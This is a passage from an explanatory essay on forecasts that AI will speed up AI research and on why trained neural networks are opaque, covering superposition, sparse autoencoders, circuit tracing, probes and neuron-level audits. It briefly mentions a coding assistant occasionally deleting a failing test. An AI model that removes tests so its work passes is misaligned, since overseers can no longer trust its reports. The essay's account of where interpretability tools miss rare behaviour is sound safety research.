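On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment came out, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. Its forecasters give a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), their version of strong AI, will arrive before 2028.

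Lifland and colleagues first separated AI's contribution to the speedup from other causes. If progress is 1.9 times its old rate and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI added 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 times the old rate, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. They estimate that the *AI 2027* scenario did not reach this level until five months later.

They stress that speeding up progress 1.7-fold is much harder than making employees 1.7 times as productive. The 15-fold yearly growth in effective compute used earlier, fivefold from computation and threefold from algorithms, shows why. Progress 1.7 times as fast would mean growth of

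15^1.7 ≈ 100-fold

a year. If computation still grew only fivefold, algorithms would have to improve 20-fold a year instead of threefold. Because experiments limit what researchers can do with extra labour, their productivity would have to rise even more than the rate of improvement in algorithms.

Lifland and colleagues then estimated the arrival of a SAR in several ways.

| Method | What it extends | Date of SAR |
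|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent pace of progress, in a straight line, to the point where AI is good enough at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Researchers' own reports of how much AI helps them, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's ratings of how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | The growing gain in research speed from each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
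| Tom Davidson's toy model | Feedback from software improvements alone | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first three methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, so they could give dates that are too late. The labour method could also give dates that are too early if researchers overrate AI's help. In Davidson's model, superintelligence arrives in around a year, but only if software improvements can sustain an acceleration by themselves, and estimates of *r* don't settle whether they can.

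The third method relies on ratings that Anthropic made using its own models. In September 2026 the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Todd, quoted by thezvi, extends the same data and projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. This projection assumes that the remaining work is about as easy to hand over as the earlier work was, but companies usually automate the easiest parts first.

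The earliest date in the table comes from the most elaborate method. The AI Futures Model runs many simulated futures, each with its own assumptions about things like the returns to research. Lifland and colleagues kept the runs that matched their reading of METR's estimate and looked at when a SAR arrived in them. They put AI's contribution in May 2026 at 1.2-fold, and the dates were later when the runs also had to match that slower progress.

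This filtering is reasonable if the model is roughly right and only its settings were uncertain. But even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, a speed-up of 1.7-fold or more by November had less than a 4% chance, and the few runs that produced one combined unusual settings. If the forecast was off because the model's structure is wrong, those runs may have reached the right number for the wrong reasons and be a poor guide to what comes next.

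### Why the earlier forecasts missed

Lifland and colleagues looked for the error in both the model's settings and its structure, but called their analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. One of their leading explanations is that a company may gain much of the benefit from AI that codes almost well enough to be an Automated Coder, so a forecast that places most of the benefit at that milestone would give dates that are too late. METR (2026) had made a related criticism of Anthropic's risk report in May, saying that it overlooked how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it.

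The forecasters have moved their dates both later and earlier. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. By February 2026, he didn't expect even coding, an earlier milestone, to be automated until 2029, but in August he gave even odds of a SAR before 2029. Less than three months later, he and Lifland both thought a SAR was likely in 2027. Lifland now expects a SAR before January 2030, the date he gave in August for the less advanced Automated Coder.

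Such a large shift after one report suggests either that the report was very informative or that the earlier forecasts were weakly supported. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had also expected less, forecasting a speed-up of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold for 2026. Thezvi was not surprised, because the companies had said much the same about themselves, and Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had given a figure of at least 1.5 about six weeks earlier.

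The speedup would be much less surprising if METR's lower estimates are right. If progress accelerated 1.4-fold, as METR estimated when it included all developers' models, and AI caused 80% of that acceleration, then AI has made progress about 1.3 times as fast, the top of Greenblatt's range. The forecast of a SAR in 2027 therefore depends a good deal on whether Anthropic's index measured the company's older models fairly.

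A real doubling of the pace could still be temporary. Suppose a field has accumulated 100 units of research effort and adds 20 a year, so the total grows by 20% in the first year. If AI doubles the yearly effort to 40 and then stops improving, the total grows by 40% in the first year, 29% in the second and 22% in the third. Progress follows the growth of the total, so it soon slows towards its old rate. It stays fast only if AI keeps raising the yearly effort, and one year of faster progress cannot show that this will happen. This especially affects estimated dates for TED-AI, because going from a SAR to strong AI within months requires sustained feedback.

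OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, slightly later than the AI Futures Project forecasts. Companies may also choose to go more slowly than they could. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, and several rivals supported him. The AI Futures Project's forecast assumed that companies would not slow down, so if they do and no SAR appears in 2027, the forecast will be neither right nor wrong.

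## Why a trained network is opaque to its makers

The people who build strong AI may not understand how it works. Alan Turing expected this of machines that could pass for people in conversation. He estimated that about sixty programmers, working as fast as he did, could write such a program by hand in fifty years. To save time, Turing (1950) proposed building a simple "child machine" and teaching it, partly through rewards and punishments. He wrote that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict the machine's behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the programmer tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every step.

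### Kinds of opacity

People call a system opaque for several reasons, and each needs a different remedy. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016) distinguishes three: the owner keeps the system secret, the observer lacks the training to read it, or the system uses data in a way that does not fit human reasoning. The third includes two separate difficulties, the number of calculations and the lack of any explanation a person could follow. If a bank scores loan applications with a neural network, a rejected applicant could face both of these difficulties, as well as the bank's secrecy and their own lack of training.

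| Kind of opacity | The applicant's difficulty | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | The bank won't release the network | Access |
| Lack of expertise | She has the network but cannot read it | Training, or an expert's help |
| Scale | Her expert can follow any one calculation, but there are billions | More time and better tools |
| No human-readable explanation | The expert's tools list every calculation, but the list gives no reason that anyone can follow | New concepts or methods of analysis, if suitable ones exist |

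Even a tiny program can be opaque if its code is kept secret. Turing set up a program on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one, though someone who had the program could have worked it out. Users of a commercial chatbot likewise see only its replies, while the company that owns it can inspect its internals. *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* (Henry, 2026) points out that the phrase "black box" blurs this difference, because people use it both for systems they cannot inspect and for systems they have inspected but not yet understood.

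Philosophers usually start from a definition of opacity that Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, gave for scientific simulations. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if she does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time, roughly the steps that matter for explaining or justifying the result. It is "essentially" opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible to know them all. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, adds that different people need to know different elements. A loan applicant may want to know which facts about her counted, while an engineer repairing the network needs to know what it represents internally. Zednik takes "impossible" to mean impossible with the time, money and computing power that people have, so with better tools some systems could stop being essentially opaque. Alvarado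 (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity does not come from the limits of the person studying the process.

### The argument in steps

The makers of a network have access and expertise, so the argument that it is opaque even to them has to rest on scale and the lack of a readable explanation:

1. Training, not a programmer, sets the parameters.
2. There are too many parameters to inspect one by one.
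3. The single parts of the network need not match human concepts.
4. A description of the parts therefore does not, by itself, explain the whole.

The makers of a deep network know its mathematics. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) calls such a network "fully transparent" in this sense, because anyone who has the parameters can write out the formula that turns its input into its output. But people still lack an interpretation of the formula that explains how the parts work together to produce the result.

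### Parameters that nobody chose

The claim about training is true of every large language model, but on its own it is little evidence that these models are opaque. Training also set the single parameter of the toy network that learned to turn 2 into 6, and anyone can see that a network with *w* = 3 multiplies by three. Training a network does not automatically give its makers the understanding a programmer might get from writing a program, but they may still be able to acquire it afterwards.

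The training procedure itself is well understood. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) notes that students often write their own version of it in a first course. How training unfolds is harder to understand. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, compare it to natural systems such as a ball on the ridge of a roof, which a slight push can send down either side. The outcome of training can likewise depend on the random numbers it starts from. It also depends on the training data, and each correction changes the network from which the program calculates the next correction. Stein and Raidl argue that training could not work as it does without these properties, so some of the opacity may be irreducible.

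Researchers have found that small networks trained on one kind of addition can learn different methods, nicknamed "clock" and "pizza", or even several methods side by side, as *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) recounts. Makers who know only the task and the training procedure therefore can't tell which method a network has learned, but they can examine the finished network to find out.

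### Too many parts to read

The strongest counterexample to the argument is a network that researchers have reverse-engineered almost completely. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that adds numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 50 = 37. The reported layer sizes imply roughly 226,000 parameters. A person reading one per second without sleeping would finish in under three days. At the same speed, a model with 100 billion parameters would take about 3,200 years.

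Nanda and colleagues did not read the parameters one by one. They looked for patterns and found that the network turns addition into rotation. It converts each number *a* into the angle

*a* × *k* × 360° ÷ 113

where *k* is a whole number called a frequency. It then combines the angles for the two numbers to get the angle of their sum. A sum above 113 takes care of itself, because a full turn leads back to the start. Finally, the network scores every possible answer *c* by the cosine of the angle for *a* + *b* − *c*, which is 1 when *c* is right.

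A single frequency would not separate the right answer from some of the wrong ones. At frequency 14, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores from frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the one that is wrong by 8 scores about 1.4.

The network did no better than chance when Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies, and slightly better than before when they removed all the others. A formula built from the five accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. Scale alone therefore does not make a network opaque, since a network with far too many parameters to read can still have a short explanation.

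But the addition network was unusually easy to understand. It had one task, and mathematicians had long known the theory that explains its method. It could be asked only 113 × 113 = 12,769 questions, so the researchers could check them all. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words and fragments could receive about 10⁹⁴ different prompts of just 20 fragments, far too many to check. Leaving 5% of a network unexplained does little harm when people can check every answer, but in a language model the unexplained part might contain the one rare behaviour its makers were looking for.

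### Neurons with several meanings

Researchers would have an easier job if each neuron stood for one thing that people have a word for. Some do. In InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, certain neurons respond to curves, and most neurons in the addition network handle a single frequency. Many others are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe an Inception neuron that responds both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars, and a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. (In 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped to shape this view of neurons, argued that many of them have a single meaning that people had missed.)

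The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that this can happen in a very small network. The network had to compress five numbers, each representing one feature, into two and then reconstruct the original five. Each feature was absent from a fixed share of the inputs and otherwise had a random strength between 0 and 1. Errors on some features counted more than errors on others.

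Two numbers mark a point on a flat surface, so a network that represents features with two numbers can give each feature its own direction, like an arrow from the centre. Only two arrows can be at right angles to each other, and any others must overlap with them. The arrangement that training produced depended on how rare the features were.

| How often each feature is absent | Inputs with two or more features present | What the network stored |
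|---|---|---|
| Never | All | The two most important features, at right angles |
| 80% of the time | 26% | The four most important, in two pairs that point in opposite directions |
| 90% of the time | 8% | All five, arranged as a pentagon |

In the pentagon, neighbouring arrows are 72° apart. Suppose that just one feature is present, at full strength, and that every arrow has length 1. The network reads each feature by measuring how far the point lies along that feature's arrow. The feature that is present reads 1. Its two neighbours each read

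cos 72° = 0.31

although they are absent, and the two features on the far side read cos 144° = −0.81. The network then adds a constant and replaces any negative result with zero. If the constant is −0.31, the feature that is present reads 0.69, and all four absent ones read zero. It comes out too weak, but the network has not mistaken any absent feature for a present one.

The network can make a serious mistake when two features are present at once. If both are at full strength and are not neighbours, it outputs zero for each of them and 0.31 for the absent feature between them. But when each feature is present only 10% of the time, two or more coincide in only about 8% of inputs, and at 1%, in about one input in a thousand. Storing all five therefore reduces the total error, because the network can recognise three more features and makes these mistakes only occasionally. If every feature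 were always present, the mistakes would be constant, and training would keep only two features.

A layer of a real language model has thousands of dimensions instead of two, and Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that when there are more features than neurons, each feature cannot have its own neuron, so some neurons must be polysemantic.

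Superposition makes rare features especially hard to find, which matters for safety. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls them natural candidates for overlap and says that frequent or safety-critical features may need cleaner directions. In the toy model, however, a feature's importance means its contribution to the training error. A feature that matters greatly to people, such as one involved in the coding assistant's occasional deletion of a failing test, might hardly affect that error, so training would do little to keep it separate.

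Elhage and colleagues warned that it was "very unclear" how far their results apply to real networks. The claim about neurons does not depend on superposition alone, though. Bricken and colleagues tried to prevent overlap by training networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and single neurons still responded to several things. They explain why with a network that has one neuron and four equally common features, A to D, each followed by a different word. The neuron can only fire or stay silent. If it fires for A alone, the network predicts A's word perfectly but has to guess among three words the rest of the time, and its average error, on the scale used to train language models, is

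¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82

If it fires for both A and B, the network always has to guess between two words, and the error is

ln 2 ≈ 0.69

The second arrangement has the lower error, so training favours a neuron with two meanings even though nothing overlaps. They concluded that changing a language model's architecture cannot give every neuron a single meaning.

### From the parts to the whole

The small worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had their complete wiring diagram since the 1980s. Yet, as Henry notes, people still argue about what the wiring does and why, which shows that a map of connections is not enough to explain a network. The diagram mainly shows which neurons connect to which. It doesn't show how strongly one neuron affects another, or always whether it excites or quiets it. The makers of an artificial network have every connection's strength, can record all of the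 network's activity, and can change any part and run it again, so they might still be able to work out an explanation from this fuller record.

Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce a mountain of tape in which nobody could recognise temperature or turbulence. The example supports the argument because this complete record is useless as it stands. Physicists still understand a good deal about water because they have concepts, such as temperature, that summarise what the molecules do.

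Researchers who lack the right concept can mistake a readable network for an unreadable one. Networks that multiply modulo 113 seemed to use a more tangled method than those that add, because no small set of frequencies stood out. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the tangle to the analysis, which used a mathematical tool suited to addition. With the version suited to multiplication, the network turned out to convert products into sums, much as people once did with tables of logarithms. To multiply 9 by 27, for example, one can write them as 3² and 3³ and add the exponents:

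3² × 3³ = 3⁵ = 243, which is 17 on a clock with 113 hours

Nobody knows whether suitable concepts exist for everything a large network does. According to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), Humphreys and Alvarado have asked whether some learned representations might be permanently unknowable because they match no familiar concept. The four-step argument shows that an explanation takes further work after training, not that any representation is permanently unknowable. The addition network shows that such work can succeed. Computability theory limits what anyone can prove about programs in general, but those limits apply to handwritten programs too.

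### Grown, not crafted

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect strong AI to be opaque as well. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they say that modern AI is "grown, not crafted", meaning that engineers understand the process that produces an AI but not the workings of what it produces. The phrase accurately describes how training sets parameters, but it is misleading about access, because engineers can record every value inside a network and change any of them at will, which a gardener cannot do with the cells of a plant.

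Any strong AI whose abilities come from training would probably be opaque too, whatever its architecture. Elhage and colleagues' result requires only that a network have fewer dimensions than features to store, that each feature be absent from most inputs, and that some step filter out small errors. A new architecture trained on varied data could easily meet all three conditions. A larger network has more dimensions, but it may also have more features to store.

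A strong AI designed by other AI systems could be easier or harder to understand than today's networks. If they wrote it as ordinary code, people could read any part of it, though a program with hundreds of millions of lines would still be too large to understand as a whole. If they designed and trained a new kind of network, people might not even understand its architecture or the rule that adjusted it during training, both of which the makers of today's networks know.

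The steam engine is an encouraging precedent, because people built it before they understood it. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a mine in 1712. Sadi Carnot published the first theory of how much work an engine can get from heat in 1824, and physicists worked out the laws of thermodynamics around 1850. Studying a working invention can produce an explanation of it, even generations later.

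The comparison with the steam engine is weaker than it looks. Newcomen lacked a general theory of heat, but he knew what every valve and piston in his engine was for, and the makers of a neural network lack that kind of account of its parts. The laws of thermodynamics also apply to every steam engine, while two networks trained on the same task may use different methods, so an explanation of one may not fit the other. Carnot's theory came 112 years after Newcomen's engine. Even if AGI arrives as late as 2050, the median date given by the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, researchers would have only 24 years, although AI that speeds up the building of networks might also speed up their study.

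## How much of a network can now be read

The addition network was unusually easy to explain. With language models, researchers have mostly tried to translate the model's activity into features that people can name, then trace how those features produce an answer. In 2026 some returned to the older idea of reading the model's neurons directly.

### Translating activity into features

The usual translator is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns from the activity of the first. It takes in the outputs of one layer at one point in a text, a list of numbers *x*, and computes a strength for each feature on a much longer list:

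*f* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*)

Training sets *W* and *b*, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The autoencoder then returns a copy of *x*, which it makes by multiplying each feature's strength by that feature's direction and adding the results. Training tries to minimise

squared error of the copy + λ × sum of the strengths

where λ sets how heavily to penalise the use of features. The penalty keeps most features at zero most of the time.

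Suppose a layer has only two neurons, which output 3 and 4, and the autoencoder has learned three directions: (1, 0) for French text, (0, 1) for questions and (0.6, 0.8) for legal language. It could copy the activity exactly as French at strength 3 plus question at strength 4, or as legal language at strength 5. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 7 = 0.7 for the pair of features and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 for the single feature, so training favours legal language. The strength would end up at 4.95 rather than 5, because the lower penalty outweighs the tiny error in the copy. This design therefore slightly understates the strength of the features it finds.

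People or other AI models name the autoencoder's features after training by looking at the text that activates them. A name can be wrong even when the autoencoder accurately reconstructs the network's activations.

The early results were encouraging. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer language model and had a rater score, on a scale up to 14, how well he could explain its neurons and features. The median neuron scored 0 and the median feature scored 12. A year later Anthropic extracted millions of features from a version of Claude. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reports that when researchers boosted a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude brought the bridge into its answers whatever the subject. This showed that the feature affected what the model wrote and was not merely correlated with it.

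### Following a computation

A list of active features does not explain how a model gets from a question to an answer. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method called circuit tracing, which works on one prompt at a time:

1. Researchers train a replacement for the model's neurons that predicts their output using sparse features.
2. They run the prompt and add a correction wherever the replacement's output differs from the original's.
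3. They hold fixed the model's "attention", which determines how much each word draws on the words before it. The effect of one feature on a later one is then its strength multiplied by the weight of the connection between them.
4. They discard the weak connections and draw the rest as a diagram.
5. They test the diagram by changing features in the original model.

Anthropic's researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their diagram of the model's computation led from "Dallas" to "Texas", and then from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". If "Texas" had a strength of 4 and its connection to "Austin" had a weight of 0.5, it would contribute 2 towards that answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", as the diagram predicted.

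The researchers also studied how Claude completed a rhyme. Given a line ending in "grab it", it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". TIME reports that they found Claude choosing candidate rhymes at the break between the lines and building the second line towards one of them. They had expected it to look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit". These experiments come close to explaining how Claude produced individual answers.

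The method often fails, however. Without the corrections, the replacement chose the same next word as the original model only about half the time. Each correction marks a part of the computation that the features do not explain. The diagrams also do not show why the model attended to some words more than others. Anthropic's researchers said they gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours to analyse.

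### Features in random networks and a dead salmon

By 2025 many researchers had lost confidence in sparse autoencoders. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes why. Different teams that mapped the same model got different features. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might also respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no apparent connection to religion. On practical tasks such as detecting lies, simpler methods usually did as well as the features or better.

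Some apparent features may have nothing to do with what a model has learned. Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on language models whose parameters were still random, and found many features that looked about as easy to interpret as those of trained models. Some features of trained models clearly did come from learned computation, but the usual summary scores often failed to distinguish trained models from random ones. A random network still turns the same word into the same pattern every time, so an autoencoder can find a "football" feature that reflects only which words tend to occur in the text.

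*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI research has many misleading findings, because several standard methods give plausible explanations even of random networks. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found spots of apparent brain activity. If a scan checks 8,000 spots and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm, about eight will look active by luck. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, state its uncertainty, and test it against specific alternatives.

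Experiments that change a feature are better evidence of what it does than a label is, because a mistaken label should lead to wrong predictions about the effect of the change. But Méloux and colleagues warn that even these experiments can produce convincing explanations of a random network. Researchers can guard against this by running the same analysis on a random network and reporting how much better it does on the trained one.

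Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called himself "a big convert to probes" in an interview with 80,000 Hours. A probe is a simple detector. To build one, researchers record a model's activity on examples with and without some property, such as dishonesty, and find the direction that best separates the two groups. A probe can detect a problem without explaining it, but researchers have to know what to look for and have examples of it. Nanda wanted a portfolio of methods that would each add some confidence in a system's safety.

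Researchers might also avoid mapping a whole model by finding a place where it gathers the information it is using. Anthropic's July 2026 paper on a "global workspace" takes the term from the psychologist Bernard Baars's theory of the mind, in which many specialised processes share a small common store. If a language model has a similar store, people could learn a good deal about its current work by reading it, though they would miss any computation that bypassed it.

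### The cat-and-car neuron reread

The move away from neurons began with examples like InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread this evidence.

Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects V shapes, which appear in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common.

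A determined reader might find something in common among almost any set of things. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* imagines a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and warships, and supposes the link is that Italy produces them all. Such an explanation is worth little if it fits only the examples that suggested it. The V-shape explanation is better because people can test it on new images, and it explains why the neuron it describes ignores one animal's face but responds to another's.

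Cammarata also reinterprets the best-known example of superposition in that network, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. Researchers had thought the network stored the car feature there for later neurons to recover. He says no later neuron reads that combination and, as far as he knows, nobody has published a second example.

Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to mix concepts developed through what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one pattern and adds related ones during training. One neuron in a language model began by detecting "iy", then detected "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Its meanings look unrelated to anyone who sees only the end result. thezvi's *I Can See Everything* reproduces a passage in which Cammarata describes a neuron that fired on "pr" but also on Bengali text and encoded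 web addresses. When he translated the Bengali and decoded the addresses, he found "pr" words there too.

Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 to test whether it had to be so hard to interpret. He used later improvements to the architecture but kept the network's size and training images the same. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original's last layer. In the retrained version, he says, 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons are easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly legible. The smaller ones had neurons for more general concepts, such as one for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds.

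This is evidence against one prediction of the superposition hypothesis, that a network short of neurons will pack unrelated features together. It suggests that an image network can also cope with a shortage by using coarser features. Overlapping features did reduce the error in Elhage and colleagues' toy network, and this evidence does not refute that result, but it suggests that the toy network's conditions may be a poor guide to those in real networks.

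For language models, Cammarata's main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The neurons in such models can have strongly positive or strongly negative outputs, so he counts each sign separately and calls it a "pole". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

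He warns that these figures depend on what counts as one job and on how weak a response the audit includes. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. His tools also reported some unrelated jobs for that neuron, but in many of those cases it was predicting the word "boat", which the tools did not detect because they analyzed only earlier words. Stronger responses are easier to explain. When he considered only strong responses, in small samples that he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

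### Why 1.7% and 90% are not comparable

Many readers compared the 90% with a figure of 1.7% from *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a 2023 OpenAI study that Cammarata had worked on. The study's test was stricter. GPT-4 read text samples that showed where a neuron fired and wrote a short explanation. It then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activity word by word, and software compared the prediction with the real activity. The 1.7% came from the study's most generous measure. Slightly more than 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons, about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

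The audit of Qwen3-32B used a newer model, better tools and a looser standard. It is easier to judge whether a neuron has one main function than to predict how strongly it will respond to every word. The closest thing to a fair comparison is a new audit of GPT-2 XL that Hindustan Times reports.

| When | Model | What counted as success | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-2 XL | A short explanation predicts the neuron's activity well | 1.7% of neurons |
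| 2026 | GPT-2 XL | The neuron has one main meaning | About 70% of 500 sampled neurons |
| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | One pole of the neuron has one main job | About 90% of poles |

Most of the rise appears with the model unchanged, so it comes from the new tools and the new standard. A sample of 500 gives a margin of error of only about four percentage points, which makes the definition of "one main meaning" a far larger source of doubt than the sample size. Counting poles also raises the share. If the two poles of a neuron were independent, both would have a single job in only

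0.9 × 0.9 = 81%

of neurons, and even those neurons could have two unrelated jobs, one for each sign. Thezvi thought that the work told people something new and important but that the apparent jump from 1.7% to 90% was not real.

### Whether descriptions predict what neurons do

In November, Cammarata's colleagues reported firmer measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which has many groups of neurons, called experts, and a router that sends each word or word fragment to a few of them. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts, the model's loss, its average error in predicting the next word, rose by only 2.9%.

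A rise that size has a small effect on average. If the loss is 2, measured in nats, the model gives the right word a typical probability of e⁻² = 13.5%. A loss 2.9% higher lowers that to e⁻²·⁰⁵⁸ = 12.8%. But an average over ordinary text is a poor measure of rare behaviour, because a weak activation that matters in one conversation out of a million would hardly change it.

Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a description of each one. Another model then used the descriptions in three tests:

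- It judged whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- It simulated the neuron's strong responses word by word, which repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the damage that was repairable at all.
- It wrote text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion words and word fragments.

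The tests check predictions on fresh text, which addresses part of the dead-salmon complaint. But random text is an easy comparison. A judge given a description that mentions Colorado should be able to tell passages about Colorado from passages about cookery, but might not be able to tell them from passages about Utah. Accuracy of 95% would also produce many false alarms for a rare event. If a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of a thousand, and the judge is right 95% of the time both when it does and when it doesn't, the judge will flag about 51 passages per thousand, only about one of them correctly.

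Repairing the damage from one neuron does not show that people could replace thousands of neurons with their descriptions, since the errors might add up. Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons really are polysemantic, and report one that mainly concerns Colorado but has a rare second role involving tornadoes.

Researchers outside Goodfire have also found evidence that neurons are useful units for reading a model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that neurons can describe a model's computation about as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder can. It also introduced a method for tracing circuits through neurons instead of those features. The method does not need a trained replacement for the model's neurons, so it avoids one source of error.

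In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, carried out on Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what makes neurons fire and what they contribute to a model's output. A neuron always pushes the output along one fixed direction, by an amount that depends on its activity. One neuron in a Llama model responds to two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it promotes the word "John". Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented related concepts.

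*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared two ways of explaining AlexNet, an image network from 2012. Explanations based on its principal components, the combinations of neurons along which activity varies most, were more complete and easier for people to understand than explanations based on single neurons. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet has the defects of early architectures, but the result is evidence against any general rule that neurons are the natural parts of a network.

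### Larger models use more neurons

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, published on 28 November, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The test measured how many of its neurons each model needed per token (a word or word fragment) to keep the rise in its loss to 2.9%. The table gives the results for models without separate experts.

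| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In all four families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. The number needed therefore rose by a factor of

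36 × 21.5 ÷ 37.9 ≈ 20

Sparsity measured as a percentage makes large models look easier to read than they are. At one second each, a person would need more than three days to read the 286,000 neurons behind a single token.

The result for the model that Goodfire tested also depends on which neurons are counted and how they are ranked. Tigges and colleagues did not include a shared expert that handles every token. When inneratom-ai included it, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, instead of 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model could stay within the same loss limit with 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, since a neuron that receives only text about chemistry will look selective for chemistry whatever it computes.

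These results do not test whether the neurons have clear meanings. A model could use 286,000 neurons per token even if each had a simple description. inneratom-ai plan a separate study of Cammarata's 90% figure. Their post had no replies, from Goodfire or anyone else, when it appeared.

### From readable neurons to a readable model

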